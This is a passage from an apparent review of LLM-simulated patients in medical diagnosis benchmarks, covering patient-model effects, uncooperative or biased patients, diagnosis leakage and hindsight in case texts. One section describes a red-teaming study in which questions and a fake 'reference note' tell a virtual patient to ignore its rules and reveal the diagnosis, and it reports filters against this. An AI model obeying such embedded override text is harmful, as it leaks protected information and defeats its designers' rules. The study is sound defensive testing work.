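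These findings may not conflict. Scores can rise or fall together while the ranking stays much the same, as it broadly did in KlinikeBench. The patient model should also matter more when its instructions leave its answers open, as in AgentClinic, than when they restrict it to a record. Researchers could test this explanation by running several patient models on the same cases under both loose and strict instructions.

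These experiments would also need more cases. If changing the patient alters the outcome in a fifth of cases, a study would need roughly 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference. That is nearly three times as many as AgentClinic used and twelve times as many as KlinikeBench used.

Testing a system with several simulators doesn't isolate the simulated patient's effect if the cases change too. *MoBayes* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system that separates reasoning from language, uses three published patient simulators. One plays cases from AgentClinic, and the other two play different sets of cases from the DDxPlus dataset. Using all three is a sensible way to check that the system works in more than one setting, but a difference between its scores could come from the cases rather than the simulators.

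### Doctor agents that question a copy of themselves

Schmidgall and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as the doctor agent, and it scored 38% with a GPT-4 patient and 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient. They had expected a larger difference because the GPT-4 patient had seemed more informative. They suggest that a model may have more trouble communicating with a different model than with a copy of itself, which would offset some of the benefit of a better patient.

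GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a GPT-4 patient than with its own, so the argument for a same-model advantage rests on comparing the two doctor agents. Switching from a GPT-3.5 patient to a GPT-4 patient raised GPT-4's score by four points and GPT-3.5's by only one. The three-point difference between these gains has a standard error of nearly seven points if the four scores are independent. AgentClinic's main results also give GPT-3.5 a score of 36.6% with a GPT-4 patient, rather than the 38% in this comparison, so the same pairing varied by more than the one-point gain.

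Language models' preference for their own writing doesn't settle the question either, because a doctor agent has to get facts from the patient, and a preference for how the patient writes may not help it do that.

A proper test would pair every doctor agent with every patient model on the same cases, several times each. Researchers could then fit a simple model to the scores:

score = overall average + doctor effect + patient effect + same-model effect

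The doctor effect accounts for some models being better at diagnosis, and the patient effect accounts for some patients being more informative. The same-model effect is whatever advantage remains when the doctor and patient are the same model. The grader should be a different model from any of them. Counting the facts each patient reveals would also help, because a doctor agent could benefit either by getting more information from its copy or by understanding the same information better.

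Fang and colleagues' full results come close to this design, with four models appearing as both doctor and patient. The table compares their scores with those expected from the doctor and patient effects alone.

| Model playing both roles | Actual score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 28 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.7 | 34 | 29.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 10 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 15.9 |

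On average, the models scored about half a point lower than expected when paired with copies of themselves. Across the 23 pairings in which both models came from the same company, the average advantage was almost zero. These results are better evidence than AgentClinic's four scores, and they make a large general advantage unlikely. But four pairings of 50 tasks each can't rule out an advantage of about five points, and a same-model effect on diagnosis could be hard to detect in a score that also depends on using the right tools.

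### Patients who withhold facts or make them up

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, to play every patient and changed how it behaved. From 107 AgentClinic cases, it kept the 85 that at least one of five doctor agents could diagnose by questioning a cooperative patient. For each case, GPT-5.2 listed 8 to 16 facts that the patient could plausibly know.

The patients could be difficult in five ways, each with a moderate and an extreme form. A language model wrote case-specific instructions for each behaviour, and the researchers checked them by hand. Benign positional vertigo, for example, causes brief spells of dizziness. The withholding patient with this condition might conceal how short the spells are, while the fabricating patient might add slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain.

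With a cooperative patient, the five doctor agents averaged 78.8%. The table gives the average change from that score in percentage points.

| Aspect of behaviour | Moderate form | Change | Extreme form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Understanding of the illness | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Consistency | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabricated symptoms | −22.4 |
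| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |

Fabrication was the only patient behaviour that significantly lowered the accuracy of all five doctor agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by eight points with cooperative patients but lost first place to GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points with fabricating ones. The 3.5-point gap is only three cases, so the large drop in Gemini's score is more certain than its loss of first place.

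Missing information can't explain most of the accuracy lost when patients fabricate. On average, diagnostic accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, while the share of the patient's true facts that came out in the conversation fell by only 6. When patients were withholding or dominant, that share fell by 8 points and accuracy by 8 to 10. Luo and colleagues conclude that false information corrupts the doctor agent's reasoning.

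But false evidence can mislead a doctor who reasons well. If a patient reports dizziness and slurred speech, a doctor would be negligent to ignore the slurred speech. The doctor agents in this experiment had no examiner to ask for test results or examination findings, so they couldn't check the patient's claims against independent evidence. In a clinic, a neurological examination might show that a claim was false.

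The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the doctor agents' lack of scepticism and their lack of any way to check what patients tell them. Luo and colleagues tried to identify which wrong diagnoses were caused by false information, but the model judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.469). A better comparison would have clinicians question the same fabricating patients. If the clinicians' accuracy also fell by about 20 points, the fabrication would have made the cases harder for anyone. A much smaller fall would mean that the doctor agents have a weakness that skilled questioning can overcome.

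The effect of withholding comes more directly from missing information, though a model that keeps asking questions may recover some of it. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 usually asked questions for 17 or 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini stopped after 9 to 11. When patients were both withholding and dominant, the share of facts revealed fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for the two models that asked for more turns and by 16 to 18 for the other two.

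Recovering more facts didn't clearly protect the diagnosis. With patients whose only uncooperative behavior was withholding facts, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Claude's by 9.4, although DeepSeek's interviews with cooperative patients were about twice as long. The difference is too small to rank the two models on 85 cases, but the results give little support to the idea that longer questioning solves the problem. To find out why accuracy fell, researchers could give the doctor agent a written case containing only the facts the patient revealed. If it still failed, but diagnosed the case correctly once the hidden facts were added, that would show that the missing facts mattered.

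Fabrication was especially harmful in combination with other behaviours. To decide whether a combination was worse than its parts would predict, Luo and colleagues calculated

O/E = (combined accuracy × baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with A × accuracy with B)

where A and B are the two behaviours. A value of 1 means that the combination did as much damage as expected if the effects were independent, and a lower value means that it did more. The doctor agents averaged 56.5% with fabrication alone and 68.9% with withholding alone. The expected accuracy with both was about 49%, but the actual accuracy was 40.2%, giving a ratio of 0.81.

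Incoherence was harmless by itself, but combining it with fabrication lowered accuracy to 40.9%, well below the expected figure of about 58%. Incoherent patients gave long answers that revealed slightly more facts than a cooperative patient's, which may be why incoherence alone did no harm. If a fabricating patient also rambles, the long answers may contain more false symptoms and make the true ones harder to pick out. The three combinations without fabrication had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09, so they were about as harmful as expected.

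These results are more useful as a stress test than as an estimate of performance in a clinic. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60 to 81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from clinicians, so some withholding is normal. But the reluctant simulated patients lowered accuracy by only about three points. The large drops in accuracy came from extreme behaviour, including inventing symptoms that pointed towards another disease.

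The patients' behaviour also stays fixed throughout the consultation. A real patient might admit to drinking heavily once a doctor has earned their trust, but these patients follow the same instructions however well the doctor agent treats them. This makes the comparison fair, but the doctor agent gets no credit for earning trust, one of the main skills a doctor would use with a secretive patient.

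### Differences in education and language

*MedRoundsQA* keeps the clinical record the same while varying the patient across six levels of education, three levels of English, three emotional states and two kinds of occupation. Education had the largest effect, with the 7- to 8-point gap described earlier between the lowest and highest levels. Diagnoses were also less accurate for patients with poor English and for those in manual jobs. Emotional state had a modest effect that varied between models.

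Differences in answer length could explain these results, even if doctor agents understand less educated people just as well. The patients' instructions vary answer length as well as vocabulary by education level. A patient who left school after the elementary grades typically answers in one to three sentences, whereas one with medical training uses five to eight. The better-educated patient can therefore reveal more facts in the same number of turns.

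Patients at the two highest levels may even suggest diagnoses. In one sample speech, a patient with medical training describes pain in the upper right abdomen and names two gallbladder conditions that might explain it. This conflicts with the general instructions, which forbid patients from drawing medical conclusions. If the model playing the patient follows the persona instead, some of the highest group's advantage comes from the patient doing part of the doctor's work.

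The occupations have a similar problem. The manual worker "tend[s] to minimize symptoms" unless they interfere with work, while the professional gives organised answers. A lower score for manual workers could therefore come from the instruction to minimize symptoms, so it doesn't show that the doctor agent treats them unfairly. A test for unfair treatment would need patients who reveal the same facts in the same order and differ only in their stated occupation.

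Comparing these personas with Luo and colleagues' patients suggests that how much information a patient gives matters more than how clearly the patient expresses it. Luo's incoherent patients were hard to follow but talked at length, and the doctor agents diagnosed them at least as well as they diagnosed cooperative patients. The less educated patients in *MedRoundsQA* were both brief and vague. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different doctor agents and cases, but a study could easily test it by giving patients at every education level the same sentence limit and forbidding all of them to name a disease.

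If the gap disappeared, it would have come from the doctor agents getting too little information rather than from trouble understanding plain speech. The agents might still be partly at fault, since a good doctor asks more questions when a patient says little. Counting the facts revealed to each doctor agent at each level of patient education would show whether the better agents obtain the missing information.

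### Patients told to hold a bias

AgentClinic's patients can have two kinds of bias. Cognitive biases affect what they think is wrong with them; for example, a patient might have researched their symptoms online and become convinced that they have cancer. Implicit biases make them distrust the doctor because of things such as the doctor's gender, race, religion or medical school. Schmidgall and colleagues add each bias as a short passage in the patient's instructions and leave the medical facts unchanged.

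With GPT-4, accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when patients had cognitive biases and to 51.3% when they had implicit biases. With Mixtral-8x7B, it fell from 37% to 35% with cognitive biases and to about 33% with implicit biases. Each biased score is an average over several biases, but the unbiased baselines have standard errors of more than three percentage points, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

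GPT-4's results don't necessarily show that it is good at diagnosing biased patients, because it did not always act as instructed. In the tests of gender bias, it openly refused to follow a bias instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues, or about 12%. This count doesn't distinguish refusals by the patient from refusals by the doctor agent, which Schmidgall and colleagues also instructed to be biased in some experiments.

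Quiet failures to follow the instruction may matter more than open refusals. Schmidgall and colleagues report that the cognitive biases were sometimes obvious, with patients dwelling on one ailment or an unimportant detail, but that the implicit biases had no observable effect on the dialogue. A patient who is supposed to distrust the doctor but answers every question normally doesn't test how the doctor agent handles distrust. The tiny drop with implicit biases is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's diagnostic skill. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be a poor model for simulating human bias because it resists such instructions.

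Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing their patient model for its ability to follow the scripts. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.5 followed all nine scripts, while the other candidates followed between two and six. They then had a model judge check 100 of the finished dialogues, and it found all the required patient behaviour in 94% of them. A small effect could mean either that the doctor agent copes well with difficult patients or that the simulated patient wasn't being difficult, so a check like this is essential before interpreting one.

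The biased patients did give their doctors lower ratings. Patients who had diagnosed themselves with cancer rated their confidence in the doctor's assessment 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale than unbiased patients. Patients who distrusted the doctor's education gave low ratings for confidence, willingness to follow treatment and willingness to return. One of them explained a rating of two by citing the doctor's medical school. That patient had been instructed to distrust the doctor for this reason, so the rating shows that the model followed its instructions and does not measure how well the doctor agent conducted the consultation.

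## How a simulated patient gives away the diagnosis in conversation

A simulated patient that says too much can make a doctor agent look better than it is, just as a difficult patient can make it look worse. AgentClinic's GPT-4 patient tended to volunteer extra symptoms, which may have made doctor agents look slightly better. At the extreme, a patient could name its own disease, and the doctor agent would only have to repeat it.

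### Five ways to leak a diagnosis

A simulated patient, such as the traveller with the pulmonary embolism, can give away the diagnosis in one line by naming the disease, using clinical terms that no patient would use, volunteering decisive facts, confirming or denying the doctor agent's guesses, or inventing symptoms typical of the disease.

| Leak | Question | Reply that leaks | Acceptable reply |
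|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the disease | "What brings you in?" | "I've got a clot in my lung." | "I've had a sharp pain in my chest since yesterday." |
| Clinical terms | "What is the pain like?" | "It's pleuritic." | "It's worse when I breathe in." |
| Volunteering facts | "When did it start?" | "Yesterday, three days after a 13-hour flight, and my calf is sore." | "Yesterday." |
| Confirming a guess | "Could it be a clot in your lung?" | "Yes, that's what it is." | "I don't know. Could it?" |
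| Inventing symptoms | "Have you coughed up any blood?" | "A little, this morning." | Whatever fixed reply the designers chose for gaps in the file |

A doctor agent that hears "pleuritic" from the patient gets a doctor's interpretation of the pain along with the symptom.

A simulated patient can volunteer information without knowing the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues point out that simulators without disclosure controls may reveal more than the doctor asked for. Capping the number of facts in each reply helps only a little. *The Dialogue That Heals* allows three, so the traveller could still mention her flight, her calf and her pill in a single reply.

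Denials can reveal as much as confirmations. If the traveller knows her diagnosis and says no to pneumonia, no to a heart attack and no to a pulled muscle, the doctor agent can work through a list of diseases, one guess per turn. If she is forbidden to confirm the right guess but still denies the wrong ones, her sudden evasiveness gives the answer away. Zhan and colleagues instruct their simulator never to reveal the diagnosis or suggest a conclusion, even if the doctor agent asks outright. Such a rule works only if the patient responds to every guess in the same way.

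Invented symptoms are the hardest leak to notice because they look like ordinary answers. Under the rule Gong and colleagues use for gaps in the file, the traveller could say she had coughed up blood. A simulated patient that has been told it has a pulmonary embolism is more likely to invent this symptom than one that hasn't. Coughing up blood then becomes a better sign of the disease in the simulation than in a clinic, and a doctor agent gets undeserved credit for relying on it.

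### Legitimate answers and earlier diagnoses

The same sentence can be a leak in one conversation and a good answer in another, depending on whether the question called for the fact and whether a real patient could have known it at that moment. If the doctor agent asks about recent travel, the patient can mention a flight, even if it strongly suggests a clot. She can also know that her calf is sore, but not what a CT scan will show before she has had one.

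Real patients do volunteer information. The traveller might bring up her calf unprompted because a friend once had a clot. Designers who want this behaviour can script it, as TeleMedBench does with its agendas, and exclude the volunteered fact when they score the doctor agent's questioning.

Some patients also know a diagnosis from an earlier illness. If the traveller had a clot in her leg at 28, "I had a DVT six years ago" would be a good answer to a question about past illnesses, even though it contains a medical abbreviation and names a closely related disease. People who have lived with a disease often learn its vocabulary, and a simulated patient that avoided those words would be less realistic.

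An earlier diagnosis becomes a problem when it is also the answer to the case. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates cases from a database of diseases and their symptoms. One published profile describes a 35-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain and headaches whose history includes a pituitary adenoma, a benign tumour of the gland beneath the brain. If the adenoma were the reference diagnosis, a doctor agent could get full marks by asking about her medical history. The fault would be in the case, and forbidding her to mention the adenoma would only make her a worse simulation of a patient.

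### What an unasked clue is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a sense of how much a patient can reveal without naming anything. Suppose that the doctor agent has heard only about the chest pain and gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 5%. The traveller then volunteers a clue that is 20 times as common in people with a pulmonary embolism as in people whose chest pain has another cause. That ratio is the clue's likelihood ratio, and 20 is an illustrative figure, not an estimate for any real symptom. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

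prior odds = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

new odds = 0.053 × 20 ≈ 1.05

new probability = 1.05 / (1 + 1.05) ≈ 0.51

One sentence the patient volunteered has raised the probability of the diagnosis from 5% to slightly over 50%. Several weaker clues can together give away more than one strong clue. Three clues with likelihood ratios of 3 have a combined ratio of 27 if they are independent, which would raise the same 5% to about 59%.

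A clue raises the probability of the diagnosis equally whether the patient volunteers it or the doctor agent asks for it, and the agent is right to use it either way. But volunteered clues distort the comparison between doctor agents. Suppose a good questioner would ask about travel in 90% of consultations and a poor one in 30%. If the patient always mentions her flight unprompted, both agents hear about it every time. This can raise their scores, and it hides the difference in how often they would have asked.

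### Searching for the name of the disease

The simplest way to detect leaks is to search the patient's replies for the name of the disease. *STAGE-Med* (2026) describes a version of this for a simulator that plays both the patient and the hospital's results system. The audit used 500 probes, 100 each about the history, laboratory tests, imaging and microbiology, and 100 adversarial ones. A language model judged each reply and counted a leak only if it literally contained the name of the principal diagnosis.

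Eight leaks, or 1.6% of the probes, remained after software then removed diagnostic terms from the replies. In all eight, the finding was itself the diagnosis, as with a broken rib, an aortic aneurysm or a faint. Rewording can't fix these, since a truthful report of an X-ray that shows a broken rib has to mention it. It makes more sense to drop such cases from a test of diagnosis, or to accept that they test only whether the doctor agent orders the X-ray.

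The judge in *STAGE-Med* ignored anything that a reply merely implied, so the audit couldn't detect most of the leaks in the table above. It would miss the word "pleuritic", the flight that the patient mentioned unprompted and the blood that the patient made up. It would also miss a plain "yes" to a correct guess, because the doctor agent would have named the diagnosis. A simple text search would miss "a clot in my lung" unless someone had listed it as a synonym, and it would wrongly flag a patient who said that her mother had once had a pulmonary embolism.

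Harada (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Educational Availability in a Large Language Model-Based Virtual Patient*, tried to make a simulated patient break its rules. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, which was meant for Japanese students practising medical interviews. Harada wrote five cases, each with a list of facts the student should find and a list of forbidden information, such as the diagnosis. Harada used software to put the same ten questions to the patient in every conversation, and ran 100 conversations under each of six conditions.

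In one condition, each question ended with an instruction to ignore the rules and reveal the diagnosis. In another, a similar instruction appeared in a "reference note" after the question, to imitate a contaminated document reaching the model. Two more conditions repeated these attacks but used a filter to delete suspicious text before it reached the model. Of the remaining two, one used ordinary questions and the other used questions with typing errors. Harada used an F1 score to measure how much of the case the questions recovered. The score combines completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it excludes the patient's opening greeting.

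| Condition | Information recovered (F1) | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.901 | 0% |
| Typing errors | 0.908 | 0% |
| Instruction in the question | 0.927 | 0.1% |
| Instruction in a reference note | 0.489 | 4.7% |
| Instruction in the question, with filter | 0.900 | 0% |
| Instruction in a reference note, with filter | 0.903 | 0% |

The automatic check found no forbidden information in any of the 600 conversations. The reference note failed to extract the diagnosis, but it nearly halved the information that the questions recovered. Refusals were too rare to explain this, so most of the loss must have come from replies that the software didn't classify as refusals. An audit that counted only leaks would have given this patient a perfect score, even though it had become much less useful to the questioner.

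Strict protection can do similar damage. Harada also replayed logged conversations to test a guard that blocked risky messages. At one setting, the guard would have refused 9% of ordinary questions. In a benchmark, those refusals would count against the doctor agent.

The absence of leaks in 600 conversations is limited evidence, because the conversations cover only five cases and the check looked for fixed patterns of words, so it could have missed a paraphrase. The patient also received all ten questions in a single request. In a real test, a doctor agent can adjust each question to the last reply, which gives it more chances to get the patient to reveal the diagnosis.

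### Asking clinicians to find leaks

Clinicians can recognise paraphrases of the diagnosis, suspicious vocabulary and answers that are too helpful, but only if researchers ask them to look. Tang and colleagues had five reviewers with clinical training each read the same 200 simulated cases from ClinDEF, and took the majority verdict on each case. They report no leakage in 99.0% of the cases, which leaves two where the majority found a leak.

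Reviewers had instructions to accept any symptom description that matched the disease without naming it, and to accept diagnostic conclusions in pathology and radiology reports. The 99.0% therefore means that the patient and examiner rarely stated the diagnosis outright, but it doesn't measure subtler leaks. Even for outright disclosure, two cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The majority vote could also hide a leak that only two of the five reviewers noticed.

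One of the published consultations shows what this definition leaves out. The patient opens by mentioning "café-au-lait spots" and a swollen eyelid. Café-au-lait spots are flat, light brown patches of skin, and having many of them is a well-known sign of neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly put that disease first on its list before asking any questions.

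The patient used a textbook term in its opening line, which its instructions forbid, yet nothing in the conversation would count as leakage. A plainer phrase such as "brown patches on my skin" would still have been a strong clue, but the doctor agent would have had to recognise what the patches were, which is part of the diagnosis.

The instructions for later replies could also leak the diagnosis. They require the patient to judge whether each question is relevant to its disease and to label its answer positive or negative accordingly. The published conversations don't show these labels, so the software may remove them. If a doctor agent could see them, it would learn after each question whether that question was relevant to the disease.

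Liang and colleagues looked for leakage in MedSP1000 at an earlier stage, when they divided each teaching case into separate packets for the doctor agent, patient, environment controller and grader. An agent running on GPT-5.5 divided the documents and then audited its own work. Its main task was to find items from the grader's checklist that remained in the doctor agent's packet, even if reworded. This precaution is sensible because a doctor agent that can see the checklist could score well without using clinical judgement.

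The audit did little to prevent leaks in conversation. The agent checked whether the script in the patient's packet was correct and detailed enough to perform, but its instructions did not include looking for the diagnosis there. It was instructed to fix problems directly and write no report, because a report could itself become a source of leaks, so there is no count of the leaks it found.

Twelve clinicians read 100 completed MedSP1000 consultations, with two reviewers for each. They rated six aspects from 1 to 5, including whether each agent kept to its role, and 97.7% of the ratings across all six were 4 or 5. Obvious breaches of role were therefore probably rare, but a simulated patient could keep to its role well and still mention a decisive fact too early.

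### Testing the patient with another model

Researchers could also measure leakage by using a second model to see how much the patient's replies reveal about the diagnosis. The three tests that follow are proposals, and there don't seem to be published trials of them with simulated patients.

Researchers could test for leaks by giving a model only the patient's side of the conversation and asking it to name the disease. A high success rate wouldn't prove that the patient had leaked anything, because a good history should point to the diagnosis. The researchers would need a comparison, such as the same model's success rate when given a list of only the facts that the doctor agent's questions had asked for. If the model diagnosed the patient more often from the actual replies than from the list, the replies must have contained something extra. This test could catch clinical terms, volunteered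 facts and invented symptoms, but it would miss a patient confirming the doctor agent's guess, because "Yes, that's what it is" doesn't identify the disease without the question.

Another test would use a doctor agent that says only "I see" or "Go on" for ten turns. A second model would then try to diagnose the patient from the transcript. Comparing that diagnosis with one made from the opening statement alone would show how much the patient gives away unasked. The closest published measure is the "cautious" score of Liao and colleagues, but it relies on real questions and word overlap, so it doesn't show whether the facts a patient gives away would help with the diagnosis.

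A simulated patient shouldn't necessarily score zero on the empty-question test, because real people often fill a silence, and encouraging them to continue is a good way to take a history. The test would be most useful for comparing two versions of a simulated patient. It would miss cases where the patient confirms the doctor's guess, and most invented symptoms, because the doctor in this test never suggests a disease or asks about a symptom.

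A scripted doctor could test whether the patient confirms correct guesses by suggesting the correct diagnosis and four wrong ones in random order. A second model would see the five replies with the disease names removed and try to pick the reply to the correct diagnosis. It would succeed 20% of the time by chance. A much higher success rate would mean that the patient was giving the answer away, even if it never said yes.

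Finding invented symptoms requires comparing what the patient says with the case file. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three annotators made this comparison for all 265 of the patient's replies in 45 conversations. Only two replies (0.75%) contradicted the patient's profile. The patient had instructions to say it didn't know when the profile had no answer. But counting contradictions misses details that the patient adds to the profile, such as the blood that the traveller invented.

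### Telling the patient its diagnosis

Designers can prevent some leaks by limiting what the patient knows. *ClinVerse* divides its patient into one part that talks and another that stores the full record. It compares this patient with an undivided one, with and without a self-check that screens each reply for information the patient shouldn't give. It measures the refusal rate, which is the share of improper requests that the patient turned down.

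| Patient | Arbitrary disclosure | Disclosure about tests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Divided | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| Undivided, with self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Divided, with self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

Neither measure was enough by itself, but together they worked much better than their separate effects would predict. If the effects had been independent, about 20% arbitrary disclosure and 51% disclosure about tests would have remained. Without the self-check, the divided patient still disclosed information about tests 66% of the time, even though it had no access to the privileged clinical evidence. Presumably it made up results or inferred them from its history, which withholding the evidence doesn't prevent.

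This weakens the case for secrecy somewhat, and it is reasonable to argue for telling the patient its diagnosis because that would help it answer questions the file doesn't cover. Suppose the doctor agent asks the traveller whether the pain eases when she leans forward, which would suggest inflammation around the heart. If she knows that she has a clot in her lung, she can say no, and she will probably say no again if asked later. If she doesn't know, she might say yes and lead the doctor agent to suspect the wrong disease.

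Some designers accept this argument, at least in part. The patient in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) has the complete case record but may not add symptoms, diagnoses or test results to it. Tang and colleagues go further by giving the patient a description of its disease, telling it that it "firmly believes" it has the illness, and asking it to improvise when its information doesn't cover a question. Their reviewers judged 93.5% of the cases realistic and medically consistent, but the study had no uninformed patient for comparison.

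Tang and colleagues also found that the ranking of 15 doctor agents barely changed whether GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the patient and examiner. The rank correlations were between 0.946 and 0.964, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the choice among those three models has little effect on the ranking. But the patient had the disease description in every version, so the result doesn't show that knowing the disease is harmless.

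A simulated patient that knows the diagnosis can draw on a description of the disease, which covers what is typical rather than what happened to this particular person. If it plays a traveller with a blood clot, it may report every textbook sign, and its answers will be consistent because they all come from the same description. It can also name the disease or confirm a guess more easily than a patient that doesn't know the diagnosis.

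A fuller file, like the scripts that Dou and colleagues use, can provide much of the same consistency. Someone who knows the diagnosis could add an answer to the question about leaning forward without telling the patient the diagnosis. Withholding the diagnosis therefore seems the better default for comparing doctor agents. The risk of sharing it is more acceptable in teaching, where a tutor can notice if the patient gives it away and an inconsistent patient may confuse the student.

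No published experiment seems to have compared a conversational patient that is given the diagnosis with the same patient without it. The closest is the audit of hindsight by Zhu and colleagues, which varied whether a simulator of test results could see the diagnosis. The difference was at most 1.4 percentage points. That is mildly encouraging, but a patient in conversation has many more opportunities to reveal the diagnosis than a test report, which has a fixed subject and format.

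The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would keep the cases, the patient model and the doctor agents the same and change only the line containing the diagnosis. They could then compare diagnostic accuracy, the number of facts the patient volunteers and its replies to right and wrong guesses. They should also count how often the patient contradicts itself, since the main reason for giving it the diagnosis is to make its answers more consistent.

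## Hindsight in the case text and in simulated test results

A simulated patient can reveal a diagnosis it was never given, because the person who wrote its case file usually knew how the case ended. Many benchmarks take their cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. By then the doctor has the test results and has seen how the treatment went, so it makes sense to record the facts that explain the outcome and leave out most of the others.

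Suppose the traveller told the emergency nurse only that her chest hurt. The nurse would write "chest pain" and note her pulse and oxygen level. A doctor writing after the CT scan would start with the flight, the sore calf and the contraceptive pill, and might not mention that she had carried a heavy suitcase up four flights of stairs, which would have made a pulled muscle seem quite likely when she arrived. The doctor's summary would be accurate and wouldn't name the disease, but the doctor would already have separated the useful facts from the distracting ones.

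*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) draws the same distinction in a study of how models gather evidence. In one condition, a model ranks the facts of a completed case without seeing the diagnosis. The paper treats this ranking only as a reference point, because a model that sees all the evidence still has an advantage over one that must decide what to ask for next.

Hindsight also affects what is missing from a file. Doctors ask more follow-up questions about the disease they suspect, so the file will probably contain more information about that disease than about other possible diagnoses. If a simulated patient gives full answers about clots and says "I don't know" to everything about the gallbladder, a doctor agent could work out which disease the real doctors were asking about.

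### Examiners that see the diagnosis

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, ran into this problem while building SDBench. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. The doctor agent reads an opening of two or three sentences, then sends all its questions and test orders to a "gatekeeper", a language model (o4-mini) that has the complete published case, including the final diagnosis.

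In early trials, many requests were for details or tests missing from the published case. The gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which hinted that the request was off track and discouraged reasonable alternatives. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. This is easier for a gatekeeper that can see the diagnosis. If the doctor agent ordered an ultrasound of the traveller's leg, such a gatekeeper would probably report a clot. That is better than the false "normal" that AgentClinic's examiner might give, but the result would be based on the diagnosis rather than on a scan.

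Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for leaks and other faults. They flagged eight, and after discussion decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. Another 21 physicians questioned the same gatekeeper about 56 of the cases and got 20% of the diagnoses right on average, so its replies evidently don't make the diagnosis obvious. However, a reviewer who reads one reply at a time can't tell whether the invented results, taken together, are more typical of each disease than real results would be.

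Nori and colleagues also say that the gatekeeper removes the hindsight bias common in educational cases. The gatekeeper can withhold the doctors' interpretations but can't restore the distracting facts that the article left out.

In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an examiner instead of prompting one. Their model, DiagGym, learned from the records of 114,239 hospital patients to predict each test result from the patient's profile and earlier results. They wanted an environment in which a doctor agent could learn by trial and error which tests to order. Real records don't allow this because they contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered.

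DiagGym's patient profile includes the final diagnosis, presumably to keep the simulated test results consistent with the disease. The doctor agent reads a separate opening text that omits the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues also discarded patients whose diagnosis appeared in their medical history, since many had transferred from elsewhere after being diagnosed.

Three physicians checked 100 of DiagGym's simulated cases and judged 95% coherent by majority vote, compared with 44 to 74% for three prompted models. This is good evidence that the results are plausible, but it doesn't test for hindsight, because an examiner that gave every patient the textbook results for their disease would probably be rated very coherent too.

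### The same admissions described in four ways

HINDAUDIT, published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure these effects. Zhu and colleagues (not the team behind TeleMedBench) used 27,489 emergency admissions from the MIMIC-IV hospital records, one per patient, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. They separated three ways hindsight could enter: the line in the examiner's instructions that names the diagnosis, the retrospective history the examiner also receives, and the case text the doctor agent reads.

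To test the case text, they described each of 1,053 admissions in four ways:

- The shortest description gave only the patient's sex and chief complaint.
- The arrival-time version gave the patient's sex and the nurse's triage record, with vital signs, a pain score and an urgency rating, and added allergies, earlier illnesses and family history.
- The benchmark-style summary came from a language model following DiagGym's instructions to include only what was known before the patient reached hospital. It also had to pass DiagGym's check that it didn't state the diagnosis.
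- The discharge history was the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4) read one description at a time and ranked the 50 groups. They could not ask questions. The table shows how often, on average, their first choice was right. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Description | Original text | Diagnosis words deleted | Replication on other patients |
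|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Arrival-time record | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The models did 14.2 percentage points better with the summary, and 19.8 points better with the discharge history, than with the arrival-time record. The gaps were slightly larger for a fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B.

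The arrival-time record was shorter and less fluent than the summary, so Zhu and colleagues had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite it as a narrative. That raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the question mattered more. One of the Qwen models then gained 10.0 points from the summary instead of 14.9, and 7.1 from the discharge history instead of 20.7, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

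They found these gaps while exploring the data after several planned tests had failed, which would normally be a reason for caution. But before running a replication, they wrote down a rule that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least five points wide. On 1,091 patients not used in the first analysis, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show that the result holds elsewhere, because all the patients came from the same American medical centre.

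### How much of the gap is hindsight

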